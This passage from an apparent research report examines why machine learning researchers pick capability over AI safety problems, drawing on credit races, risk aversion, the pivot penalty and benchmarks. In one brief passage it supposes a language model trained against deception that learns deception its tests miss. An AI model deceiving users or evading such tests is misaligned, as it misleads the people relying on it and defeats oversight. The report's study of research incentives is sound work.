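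The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Support for giving safety more priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, yet safety's share of papers was still only 1 per cent in 2022. Most of the growth came after 2023, a period for which there is little good evidence on opinion. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 per cent had preferred slower progress in AI generally. The questions differ too much for a firm comparison, but a real change in opinion could have contributed to the recent rise in safety papers.

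People who are concerned about safety sometimes still work on capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. A researcher may therefore share the signatories' concern and still work on whatever the employer needs.

People may also adjust their beliefs to suit their work. When Field asked whether catastrophic risks were overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Worried people may choose safety jobs, or people who build capable systems may come to worry less about them. Telling which would require surveying the same researchers before and after they changed topic.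 If people often adjust their beliefs this way, belief will look in these surveys like a stronger cause of problem choice than it is.

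## How does competition for credit spread researchers across problems?

Some machine learning researchers think alignment is more valuable to work on than other problems but still work on something else. Sociologists and economists of science explain such mismatches by pointing out that scientists need jobs and grants whatever they believe, and get them largely by winning credit from other scientists.

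### Recognition and the priority rule

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition is the only property scientists have in their discoveries. An inventor can patent a device and charge people to use it, but a scientist has to publish a finding to get credit for it, and then anyone can use it for free. Under the priority rule, nearly all the credit goes to whoever was first, which is why Newton and Leibniz quarrelled bitterly over calculus.

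The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought such accounts made science sound too harmonious. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975), he objected that the phrase "scientific community" hid the way some scientists dominate others, and wrote instead of a "scientific field" in which they compete. Reputation works as a kind of capital in this competition. Past recognition brings students, equipment and attention, which make further recognition easier to win, so choosing a topic is also an investment in future recognition.

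Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much the winner of a race gains. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists must deposit a protein's structure before a journal will publish it. The archive hides each entry until about the time of publication, so Hill and Stein could find 1,611 races in which separate teams had worked out the same structure before any of them could see a rival's entry.

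Losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning ones and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but they still got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. A well-known laboratory got 65 per cent of the citations when it beat an obscure one, while an obscure laboratory got only 46 per cent when it beat a well-known one.

Scientists greatly overestimate the penalty for losing a race to publish. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put it at 59 per cent of citations. They also thought they had a 27 per cent chance of losing a race between submission and publication, but the true figure was about 3 per cent. People choose problems according to the rewards they expect, so a strict priority rule may describe their choices better than the rewards they receive.

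### How selfish scientists can divide the work

Competition for credit may spread scientists across different approaches better than a pure love of truth would. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, the first of which they all agree is more promising. If they all use the first method, nobody will be working on the second in case the first fails.

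Kitcher then supposes that the chemists want to win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Say there are 30 chemists, and the first method has a 60 per cent chance of working and the second 30 per cent, provided enough people use them. If everyone uses the first method, each chemist has a 2 per cent chance of the prize. Anyone with a better than 2 per cent chance of making the second method work alone would do better to switch. Others follow until about 20 chemists use the first method and 10 the second. Each then has a 3 per cent chance, and nobody gains by moving. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of finding the structure has risen from 60 to about 90 per cent.

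This works only if one person can make some progress alone. Suppose the second method needs nine people to reach its full potential, and the first few achieve little. Under one of Kitcher's formulas, a chemist who switched alone would halve their chance of the prize, to about 1 per cent, so nobody would switch. If the director of a laboratory moved nine people together, each would have a chance of just over 3 per cent. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy in laboratories can make science more flexible.

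Michael Strevens, another philosopher, used similar reasoning to explain why the runner-up gets so little credit. He argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that a second success usually brings society little extra benefit. For example, once one team has found a molecule's structure, finding it again adds almost nothing. In such cases, he argues, rewarding only the first success is a good way to get scientists to divide their effort efficiently.

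Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this takes the reliability of the first result for granted. If that result might be wrong, repeating the experiment is useful, but the priority rule discourages it. Kitcher's argument also requires scientists to know how likely each method is to work, which he admits is an idealisation. Michael Weisberg writes in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the models behaved qualitatively differently. They doubt the models show that the priority rule can ensure the best division of labour.

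People who want credit can also crowd onto the same problem. For example, two researchers might choose between a problem that deserves 10 units of credit and one that deserves 4. Either researcher could solve either problem, and if both choose the same one, they split the credit. Both will choose the bigger problem, because half of 10 is more than 4, and nobody will solve the smaller one. If their colleagues gave 6 units for the smaller problem, which is more than it deserves, one researcher would switch and both problems would get solved.

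Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that giving some questions or some researchers more credit than they deserve can make a whole community more productive. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases where the credit system can't produce an efficient division of labour.

### A model of the decision to enter a race

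Bergstrom and colleagues model scientists who can either continue their everyday research or join a race to solve one big problem. Each scientist's decision depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Credit for the first person to solve the problem | 20 |
| d | Difficulty of the problem | 5 |
| x | Opportunity cost, the value of the everyday work a scientist gives up, per unit of capital and time | 1 |
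| F | Cost of entry, such as learning a technique or equipping a laboratory | 4 |
| h | A scientist's capital, which includes ability, money, equipment, staff and contacts | 10, 5 or 4 |

The moment of discovery is random. A scientist's chance of solving the problem in any short period depends on h divided by d, however long the scientist has already been trying. If H is the combined capital of everyone in the race, a scientist has a chance of h/H of finishing first, and the race lasts d/H on average. The scientist's expected payoff is

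U = V × h/H − x × h × d/H − F

The first term is the credit multiplied by the chance of winning it. The second is the everyday work the scientist gives up while the race lasts, and the third is the cost of entry. The formula simplifies to (V − xd) × h/H − F. Staying out has a payoff of zero, so a scientist joins when U is positive.

In the paper's example, three experts on ancient languages hear that someone has found a sequence of Stone Age symbols in an Australian cave. Alice is renowned and has a capital of 10. Bob, in mid-career, has 5, and Carol, who is just starting out, has 4. Here V − xd is 15. If Alice and Bob join the race, H is also 15, so Alice expects 15 × 10/15 − 4 = 6 and Bob expects 15 × 5/15 − 4 = 1. If Carol joined too, H would rise to 19 and she would expect 15 × 4/19 − 4, a loss of about 0.84.

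Carol therefore stays out. None of the three can do better by changing only their own decision, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. In a second equilibrium, Alice and Carol take part and Bob stays out. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first more plausible because Carol would lose 0.84 by wrongly joining Alice and Bob, while Bob would lose only about 0.05 by wrongly joining Alice and Carol. Bob would also give up more than Carol would by wrongly dropping out. They prove that in larger groups, too, this test favours the equilibrium in which the scientists with the most capital take part.

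If the credit is only 12, V − xd falls to 7. Alice expects a payoff of 3 from working alone. Bob would lose about 1.67 by joining her and Carol would lose 2, so only Alice works on the problem. The average time to a solution rises from 0.33 to 0.5, although the problem is no harder.

| Credit (V) | Who joins the race | Average time to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Nobody | No solution |
| 9 to just under 17 | Alice | 0.50 |
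| 17 to just under 24 | Alice and Bob | 0.33 |
| 24 or more | Alice, Bob and Carol | 0.26 |

Credit affects participation in steps. Raising it from 10 to 16 doesn't change who participates, but raising it to 17 brings in Bob. Participation depends as much on the rewards of the alternatives as on credit. If credit V stayed at 20 but everyday research became 2.6 times as rewarding, V − xd would again be 7, and Bob would leave.

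The payoff formula doesn't include what a solution is worth to society. Bergstrom and colleagues separately calculate the best number of participants for society by comparing the benefit of an earlier solution with the cost of extra participants. Suppose society bears the same costs as the scientists and discounts the future at 0.5 per unit of time, the rate Bergstrom and colleagues use in another example. If the solution is worth 1,000 to society when it arrives, society does best when all three people compete. If it is worth 50, society does best when Alice works alone. A credit of 20 brings in two people in both cases, which is too few in the first and too many in the second.

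The chance to publish partial results can also keep people away from the hard part of a problem. In another of the paper's examples, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks. The first stage, sequencing genomes, is easy to enter and brings twice as much credit as the second, working out the mechanism. If they can publish the first stage separately, Elton works on it and then leaves Daniela to do the second alone. If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay to the end, and they would finish in about 2.3 units of time on average instead of 2.4. The difference is small, but it shows that sharing results early does not always speed up research.

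There is some evidence that scientists compete more over problems that promise more credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to have teams racing to solve them than those at the 10th. Teams also completed them more than two months faster, and the results were of lower quality. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers expected more competition for a project when Hill and Stein described it as having higher potential.

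### Credit for safety problems

These studies concern science in general, so applying them to AI safety is inference. Most obviously, V for a safety problem may be far below what a solution would be worth to society. Credit comes from other researchers, but the benefits of a safer system go mostly to people who never review or cite a paper. When a safety method prevents an accident, there is also no event to show that it worked. Bergstrom and colleagues allow for cases in which academia undervalues a problem that matters greatly to society.

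The other terms in the formula may also discourage safety research. If the growth of AI has made capability research more rewarding, researchers give up more by leaving it, and they could stay away from safety problems even if the credit for solving them had not changed. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. A harder problem makes the race longer, so entrants give up more of their everyday work.

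A second possibility is that nobody can tell who solved a safety problem first. Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", and protein structures suited Hill and Stein's study partly because each has one right answer. Many safety problems have no agreed test for a correct answer. If a team trains a language model to stop deceiving its users and the model passes every available test for deception, the training may have worked, or it may have produced deception that the tests miss. Several teams could claim success on the same problem, and their colleagues would not know whom to credit.

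This uncertainty reduces the credit a researcher can expect. If Bob thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that colleagues would recognise a correct solution, his expected credit falls from 20 to 12, and he does not work on the problem.

A successful attack on a safety method is much easier to recognise than a successful safeguard, because anyone can run the attack and see the method fail. The priority rule may therefore draw researchers towards breaking safeguards rather than building them. Papers on red-teaming do outnumber those on safeguards at the main conferences, but the gap is modest and could have many other causes.

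Strevens's defence of the priority rule also seems weaker for safety. A second way of detecting deception is valuable because the first may fail, and it is also valuable to check carefully whether the first works. The priority rule gives researchers little reason to do either.

Many capability problems also have no clear end point, so the contrast with safety problems is easy to exaggerate. Developers can always make a language model better, and no single paper solves the problem of building a good one. Capability researchers often use benchmark scores to show progress, and some safety researchers can do the same. Competition may even be less intense in a field whose problems have no single right answer. Hill and Stein suggest that losing a race to publish may hurt researchers more in structural biology than in economics, because two papers on the same protein are closer substitutes than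 two economics papers on the same question. Two alignment papers on the same question may also differ enough for both to get credit.

### Other motives and less crowded problems

Researchers also follow their curiosity and their conscience. Kitcher lists perseverance, personal and national loyalties, and devotion to political causes among the motives that can improve the division of labour. The model can include such motives by adding their value to the payoff. When the credit is 12, Bob would lose 1.67 by joining Alice, so he would join if the work gave him satisfaction worth 2. A moderate sense of duty could therefore make up for a moderate lack of credit. A professor with a permanent post can probably act on that duty more easily than a student who needs publications to get a first job.

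How much credit influences scientists also depends on their employer. Some structural biologists work in publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20 per cent of the structures these groups deposit appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 per cent of other structures. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that the quality of work on high-potential proteins fell less in these groups than in other teams. This suggests that scientists behave differently when their jobs depend less on being first.

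Even people who care only about credit have a reason to consider a neglected field, because they will have fewer rivals there. Carol would lose by joining Alice and Bob in the race for 20 units. If she could work alone on a safety problem worth 12 units, with the same difficulty and costs, she would expect to gain 3. Bob would also expect to gain 3 by working on that problem alone, compared with 1 from racing against Alice. If both problems are open, either Bob or Carol will end up working on the safety problem.

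Crowding in capability research could therefore be one reason for the recent growth in safety papers, especially since most come from people outside the safety organisations. Kitcher's point about critical mass might explain why the growth took so long to start. When only 1 per cent of papers were about safety, a newcomer would have had few collaborators or informed reviewers, and each new arrival would have made the field a little easier for the next. But many other processes would produce the same pattern of slow and then rapid growth. The advantage of an empty field is also smaller than in the model if the losers of a race still get substantial credit, as they do in structural biology.

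The credit for solving safety problems can rise as well. A growing field has more people to cite each paper, and prizes or the interest of famous scientists might add to its prestige. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest extending their model so that the value of a solution depends on how many people are looking for it. New entrants might then, up to a point, attract others instead of putting them off. The steps in the example suggest that a rise in credit could have no visible effect for some time and then bring in new people quickly.

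The model predicts that the scientists with the most capital will be the first to take up a big new problem. This fits safety research poorly, because newcomers on the MATS fellowship have led about as many safety papers as Google DeepMind. The most likely reason is that the basic model assumes that everyone has the same opportunity cost per unit of capital and the same cost of entry. Bergstrom and colleagues show that their result can hold when opportunity costs differ, but only within limits. A scientist like Alice may have a laboratory working on something else, while a newcomer has no established line of research to abandon and may have much of the cost of entry covered by a fellowship.

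## Why do researchers avoid risky projects and new fields?

A researcher who leaves an established line of work takes two risks. The new project may fail, and even if it succeeds, it may get less attention from other researchers than the researcher's usual work. This loss of attention is part of the switching cost, which is the time, output and reputation a researcher gives up by moving to a new topic. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from other sciences, especially biology and medicine, so it should be applied to machine learning with some care.

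### How often scientists take risks

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers whose indexers list the chemicals each article discusses. They counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared on the same article's list. This gave them a yearly map of the connections scientists had already made, which by 2008 included 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. The chemicals formed clusters that roughly matched subfields. The researchers could then classify each link in a new article as one of five strategies.

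| Strategy | What the article links |
|---|---|
| Jump | A chemical that no earlier article had covered |
| New consolidation | Two known chemicals in the same cluster, for the first time |
| New bridge | Two known chemicals in different clusters, for the first time |
| Repeat consolidation | Two chemicals in the same cluster that others had already linked |
| Repeat bridge | Two chemicals in different clusters that others had already linked |

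Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent were new links between known chemicals and 1.8 per cent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of unexplored to known links rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008.

These shares exaggerate how cautious scientists are, because a failed project usually produces no article and risky projects presumably fail more often. Foster and colleagues therefore also looked at rewards. They sorted whole articles into repeat projects (nothing new), new projects (at least one new link) and jump projects (at least one new chemical). In the three years after publication, repeat projects received 8.38 citations on average, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90.

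A scientist who wanted only to maximise average citations would multiply the average for each type of project by its chance of leading to a publication. A jump is worth trying if it succeeds at least 65 per cent as often as a repeat (8.38/12.90), and a new project if it succeeds at least 76 per cent as often. For example, if nine out of ten repeat projects led to a publication, almost six out of ten jumps would have to do the same. Foster and colleagues think jumps are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that repeating known links is probably the better way to collect citations.

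That conclusion depends on a guess about failures that nobody counted. Also, if the scientists who attempt jumps are unusually able, an ordinary scientist should expect fewer than the average 12.90 citations from one, and would need an even higher chance of success to justify trying.

Some scientists take the risk anyway, and Foster and colleagues think they hope for exceptional recognition. Articles by the winners of 137 scientific prizes contained more jumps and more new consolidations than articles in general. But this doesn't show that boldness is a good way to win a prize, because the comparison leaves out scientists who were equally bold and failed.

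### Why scientists play safe

Scientists may avoid a risky project even when it would produce more on average than a safe one. Suppose a safe project has a 90 per cent chance of producing something worth 1, and a risky project has a 30 per cent chance of producing something worth 4. The safe project is worth 0.9 on average and the risky one 1.2. If a hundred researchers all chose risky projects, the expected total would be 120, compared with 90 if they all chose safe ones.

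A researcher's first success may matter more to their career than later ones, however, because one good paper may get them a job, and without it they may have to leave research. Economists call such a person risk-averse, and often model this by taking the square root of the reward, so a result worth 4 has a utility, or personal value, of only 2. The safe project still scores 0.9, but the risky one falls to 0.6 (0.3 × 2). This researcher would choose the risky project only if its chance of success rose above 45 per cent or its reward rose above 9.

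Universities and funders could keep researchers from avoiding risky projects by rewarding them equally whether or not their projects work. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why they don't. In the paper's model, each researcher chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Hard work is tiring, but a risky project is no more tiring than a safe one. The rest of the scientific community sees and rewards only the result.

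A hiring committee can't tell how hard a stranger at another university worked, so a failed project may mean that the researcher took a risk or that they did little work. If the research community rewarded failed projects as much as successful ones, people could collect the reward without doing anything. The community therefore has to reward publishing more than not publishing, which penalises people who worked hard on a risky idea and were unlucky. If it could see effort, it would reward everyone who worked hard equally, and researchers could take as much risk as was best for science without fearing failure.

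Very large rewards for major discoveries could restore risk-taking. Gross and Bergstrom show that such rewards would leave scientists worse off, because many would work hard and receive little. Scientists largely set their own rewards by reviewing one another's papers and hiring one another, so they settle on more equal rewards, which lead to less risky research.

In one of their examples, a researcher who works as hard as possible on a project with risk r has a 1 − r chance of publishing, and the published work has an average value of r. The average project is then worth r × (1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is 0.5 and half of all projects fail. If scientists have square-root utility, the reward scheme they like best leads them to take less risk than this and work less hard, which lowers output to about 0.203, or 19 per cent below the maximum.

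Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects nothing but the chance of publishing. A more realistic numerical example gave the same result, but they could not rule out exceptions. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each attempts a single project.

The assumption of a single project matters because researchers who attempt several can offset failures with successes. In the earlier example, a risk-averse researcher who cared about the total value of four projects would still narrowly prefer four safe ones, which have an average utility of 1.89, against 1.87 for four risky ones. With five projects, the risky ones have the higher average utility, 2.18 against 2.11. Short projects therefore make risk easier to bear, as long as the researcher can finish enough of them before the next job application.

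### Caution without calculation

Cautious science could also spread without researchers comparing their chances of success. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates a community of 100 laboratories, some always cautious and the others always risk-taking. A cautious laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns 1 unit of credit each time. Risk-taking laboratories earn more per success, but their success rates are lower and vary widely, and many never succeed. In each round, an old laboratory closes and one with a lot of credit produces a successor with the same style of research, as when a successful professor's student starts a group.

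This process can favour risk-takers, which O'Connor had not expected. In one set of simulations, a risky success earned 7 units. The average risk-taking laboratory started out earning about 0.36 units a round, less than half the 0.8 that a cautious one earned. But the best risk-taking laboratories succeeded up to 18 per cent of the time and earned about 1.26 units a round. Only the most successful laboratories produce successors, so the many failures hardly affected the outcome. Stronger competition for jobs helped the risk-takers further, although other philosophers had argued that it would make science more cautious.

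The result depends on whether students inherit their professor's success as well as the taste for risk. If a student of the best risk-taking laboratory also succeeds 18 per cent of the time, that laboratory's successors continue to flourish. If the student has to find a new risky idea with its own odds of success, the student's laboratory is likely to be average among risk-taking ones, and cautious laboratories usually take over. O'Connor thinks the second case is common, because a student of Einstein can't be expected to repeat Einstein's success, while a student of someone who documents salamanders can continue that work.

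O'Connor presents the simulations as showing how caution might spread, not how it did. They still suggest that persuading individual researchers to be bolder may not change science for long. If those researchers have nothing reliable to teach their students, the next generation may be just as cautious.

### The pivot penalty

A project that is safe for one researcher can be risky for another who comes to it from a different subject. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured what happens to scientists who change subjects.

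They compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited over the previous three years. The resulting pivot score runs from 0, for a paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for a paper that cites none of the earlier journals. In 2020, for example, someone who had worked on crime statistics scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. A vaccine researcher who moved from HIV and influenza to the new virus scored 0.51, and a virologist who already studied coronaviruses scored 0.18.

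Hill and colleagues found that papers tend to have less impact the further they move from their author's earlier work, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. They counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 per cent of those closest to their author's earlier work were high-impact, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it.

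Papers that make large pivots are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed about 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with only about two-thirds of those with the largest. The citation figures therefore understate the penalty, since they cover only published papers.

Some of the penalty may come from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't, rather than from pivoting itself. For instance, people may change topic because their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues controlled for stable differences between people by comparing each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, this reduced the penalty by 45 per cent. With this control, a complete change of direction lowered the chance of a high-impact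 paper by about 4 percentage points, instead of 7.5.

They also studied unplanned changes of direction. When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists who have built on it have a reason to change direction. Those who had cited the retracted paper more than once made larger pivots afterwards than similar scientists, and their chance of writing a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. This is better evidence that pivoting itself does harm, but a retraction also makes some of these scientists' knowledge less useful, which could reduce their impact even if they had not pivoted.

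COVID-19 was a harder test of the pivot penalty because the subject was urgent and of worldwide interest. Many scientists moved far from their earlier work to study it, often in larger teams and with new co-authors. The penalty still appeared regardless of team size, new collaborators or grant funding, but it was less consistent across fields. Papers with larger pivots did worse in 59.5 per cent of fields for COVID-19 research, compared with 89.5 per cent for other research in the same year. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of that difference could be chance, but strong demand for a topic may also partly protect newcomers.

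Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise an outside evaluation of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' study. The evaluator praised the data but thought the team had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards of pivoting might arrive later, or that journals' preferences might have changed, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. Hill and colleagues answer two of these points well. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they measure distance using 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals.

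A stronger objection is that citation counts miss some benefits of changing topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and later struggled to get funding. Many changed topic, and those who made larger changes tended to receive fewer citations. But those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding, so changing topic may have kept some laboratories open.

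Other studies suggest that how much changing topics harms a scientist's career depends on when they do it. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that biomedical researchers get about 26 per cent more citations per paper in periods when they are one standard deviation more specialised, though this advantage shrinks over a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists change topic less often than others in their first 12 years and more often after that. Switching has nevertheless become more common overall, so the harm doesn't stop scientists from doing it.

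Researchers who know someone in a new field may face a smaller penalty for moving into it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes already face a penalty for changing discipline, but that the penalty is about three-quarters smaller if one of their referees publishes in the discipline they want to enter.

### Is safety research risky or distant?

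Hill and colleagues' measure of pivots doesn't suit machine learning well. Their database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can seem to pivot when they have only cited this year's conference instead of last year's. Pivots were positively related to impact in three small areas of computer science, but the larger areas showed the usual penalty. Machine learning researchers therefore probably face a penalty too, though its size is uncertain.

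Moving from capability to safety is also usually a much smaller change than the moves that produce the largest penalties. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching between the 22 broad fields in their data is associated with a drop of about 40 per cent in the chance of a high-impact paper. Someone who moves from image recognition to adversarial robustness stays within computer science, can submit to the same conferences, and can keep their data, code and most of what they know about training models. Their first experiment might be an attack on a model they have already built, and if it fails, they could try another the following week.

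Interpretability takes more learning because newcomers have to master its techniques. But they still study neural networks, and they can do a good deal with small models that anyone can download. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the procedures a network has learned. That number had grown 3.7-fold, and no comparable topic shrank as it grew. Some researchers may therefore have added an interpretability project to their existing work, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving that work up.

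By contrast, a specialist in training neural networks who wanted to do conceptual research, such as agent foundations, would need logic, decision theory and perhaps philosophy, and would find little use for code or computing power. Just stating the question properly might take a year. If the attempt then failed, the researcher would have no dataset or software to show for it, and a hiring committee would struggle to tell bad luck from idleness, as Gross and Bergstrom describe. A student might also learn the professor's interests without learning any method that reliably leads to results, as in O'Connor's simulations.

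If these drawbacks influence which problems researchers choose, safety research should have grown mainly where projects are short and methods familiar. The mix of safety papers broadly fits this prediction. *Whose Safety?* reports that robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. The share for agent foundations would have fallen as other safety research grew, even if no theorists had left the subject.

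This explanation fits the data only partly. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent of safety papers over the same period, although it is easier to enter than agent foundations. The early percentages also come from very few papers and don't match the conference classification, in which robustness ranks first for 2020. *Whose Safety?* connects the change to the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack and protect. Demand for work on chatbots could have produced much the same pattern even if every safety problem had been equally risky.

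Caution does not automatically favour capability problems either. An ambitious new design for a neural network can fail as easily as an ambitious new safeguard, and a cautious researcher in either area can test a small variation on a known method. For a long time, though, safety had too few known methods to vary. When the three main conferences accepted only a few dozen safety papers a year, most safety projects must have been closer to trying something new than to repeating earlier work. Now that they accept several hundred, a newcomer can improve on a published attack or apply a published interpretability technique to another model.

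Recognition is probably also less of an obstacle than it was. According to ETO, AI safety articles published from 2019 to 2024 averaged 48.1 citations if they had American authors and 35.5 if they had Chinese authors. But a few famous papers can raise an average greatly, so a newcomer can't count on as many.

Switching to safety research may have become easier at about the time that safety papers became more common. In 2019, a specialist in image recognition or robotics who took up alignment would often have had to learn a new kind of system. Many capability and safety researchers now study the same language models with the same tools. Someone who knows how to train a model to write better code can use much of that knowledge to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This could help explain why safety's share rose so quickly after 2023, even though researchers had been cautious all along.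 To check, one could look up what people who recently published safety papers had worked on before, and measure how far they moved by topic instead of by journal. If most had already been working on language models, easier switching would be a more convincing explanation than a new willingness to take risks.

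## How do benchmarks decide which problems attract researchers?

A benchmark makes a problem easier for newcomers to take up because it defines the problem, supplies the data and settles how to compare results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a benchmark's four parts: a learning problem, which fixes what a program has to predict; a standard dataset, split into training and test examples; a formula for the score; and a public leaderboard that ranks the results. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, the program has to recognise handwritten digits, and its score is the percentage of test images it gets right.

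### How a benchmark makes a project cheaper

A doctoral student with an idea for a better way to classify images can download a benchmark's data and start training a model the same day. Without a benchmark, the student would have to decide which images matter, collect them, pay people to label them and then persuade other researchers that the test was fair.

A benchmark score shows a student whether an idea works. If accuracy falls, the student can drop the idea after a week and try another. This makes it safer to try a new method on an existing question.

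Benchmarks also save time for reviewers, who can compare a new score with earlier ones in a table without accepting the paper's theory or judging how much its question matters. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. A public score also helps show who achieved a result first, which matters under the priority rule.

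The model of scientific races by Bergstrom and colleagues shows how a lower entry cost can draw another researcher to a problem. In their example, Carol, the most junior of three experts on ancient languages, stays out because entry costs 4 units and would leave her with an expected net loss of 0.84. If a shared dataset cut the cost to 3, she would expect a net gain of about 0.16 and would join the other two.

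A good benchmark saves researchers work whether or not the problem it measures is important. Researchers may therefore crowd onto problems that happen to have good benchmarks, while anyone who wants to work on an equally important problem without a benchmark has to build one first.

### ImageNet and the narrowing of machine learning

Koch and Peterson, who interviewed researchers, executives and officials, trace benchmarking to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which wanted to know what it was paying for. For decades it had given leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and some judged it by how nervous the speakers seemed at meetings. In 1985, when money was short and AI researchers had failed to keep many of their promises, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition. Teams would write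 speech recognition programs, DARPA would test them on recordings the programs had never processed, and the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods.

In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on explicit rules. The statistical program won decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams. In this case, a benchmark drew researchers towards an approach that many linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering".

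ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, later did the same for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the annual ImageNet competition to 2010–2017. In 2012, when the collection had about 1.3 million photographs, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any rival. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around neural networks and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds.

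Koch and Peterson estimated how often researchers published on each method between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly the same even as the field grew. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks. If record scores matter most, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the current best method. Researchers who start from a different method may need years to catch up, even if their method has advantages that the score doesn't measure, such as needing less data or being easier to explain. Authors used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from few examples, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

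*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and large networks influenced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and large networks are hard to judge by anything except a benchmark because nobody can easily see how they work.

This history doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks. Neural networks may have displaced other methods mainly because they worked better, and Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to cheaper computing and company money. They also measured a narrowing of methods rather than problems, so their findings don't show that benchmarks draw researchers away from safety. That effect is plausible, though, because a cautious researcher choosing between a capability problem with an accepted benchmark and a safety problem without one has an obvious reason to prefer the capability problem.

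Benchmarks also have strong defenders. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical case against them and the criticism that they favour big companies, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, once compared researchers who keep to methods they can analyse mathematically to someone looking for lost car keys under a street light. The comparison applies equally to researchers who keep to problems with good benchmarks.

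### What authors tell reviewers they value

If reviewers judge papers largely by scores, authors are likely to justify their work more by its performance than by its use to society. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2022) found this pattern in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions by the qualities each sentence praised.

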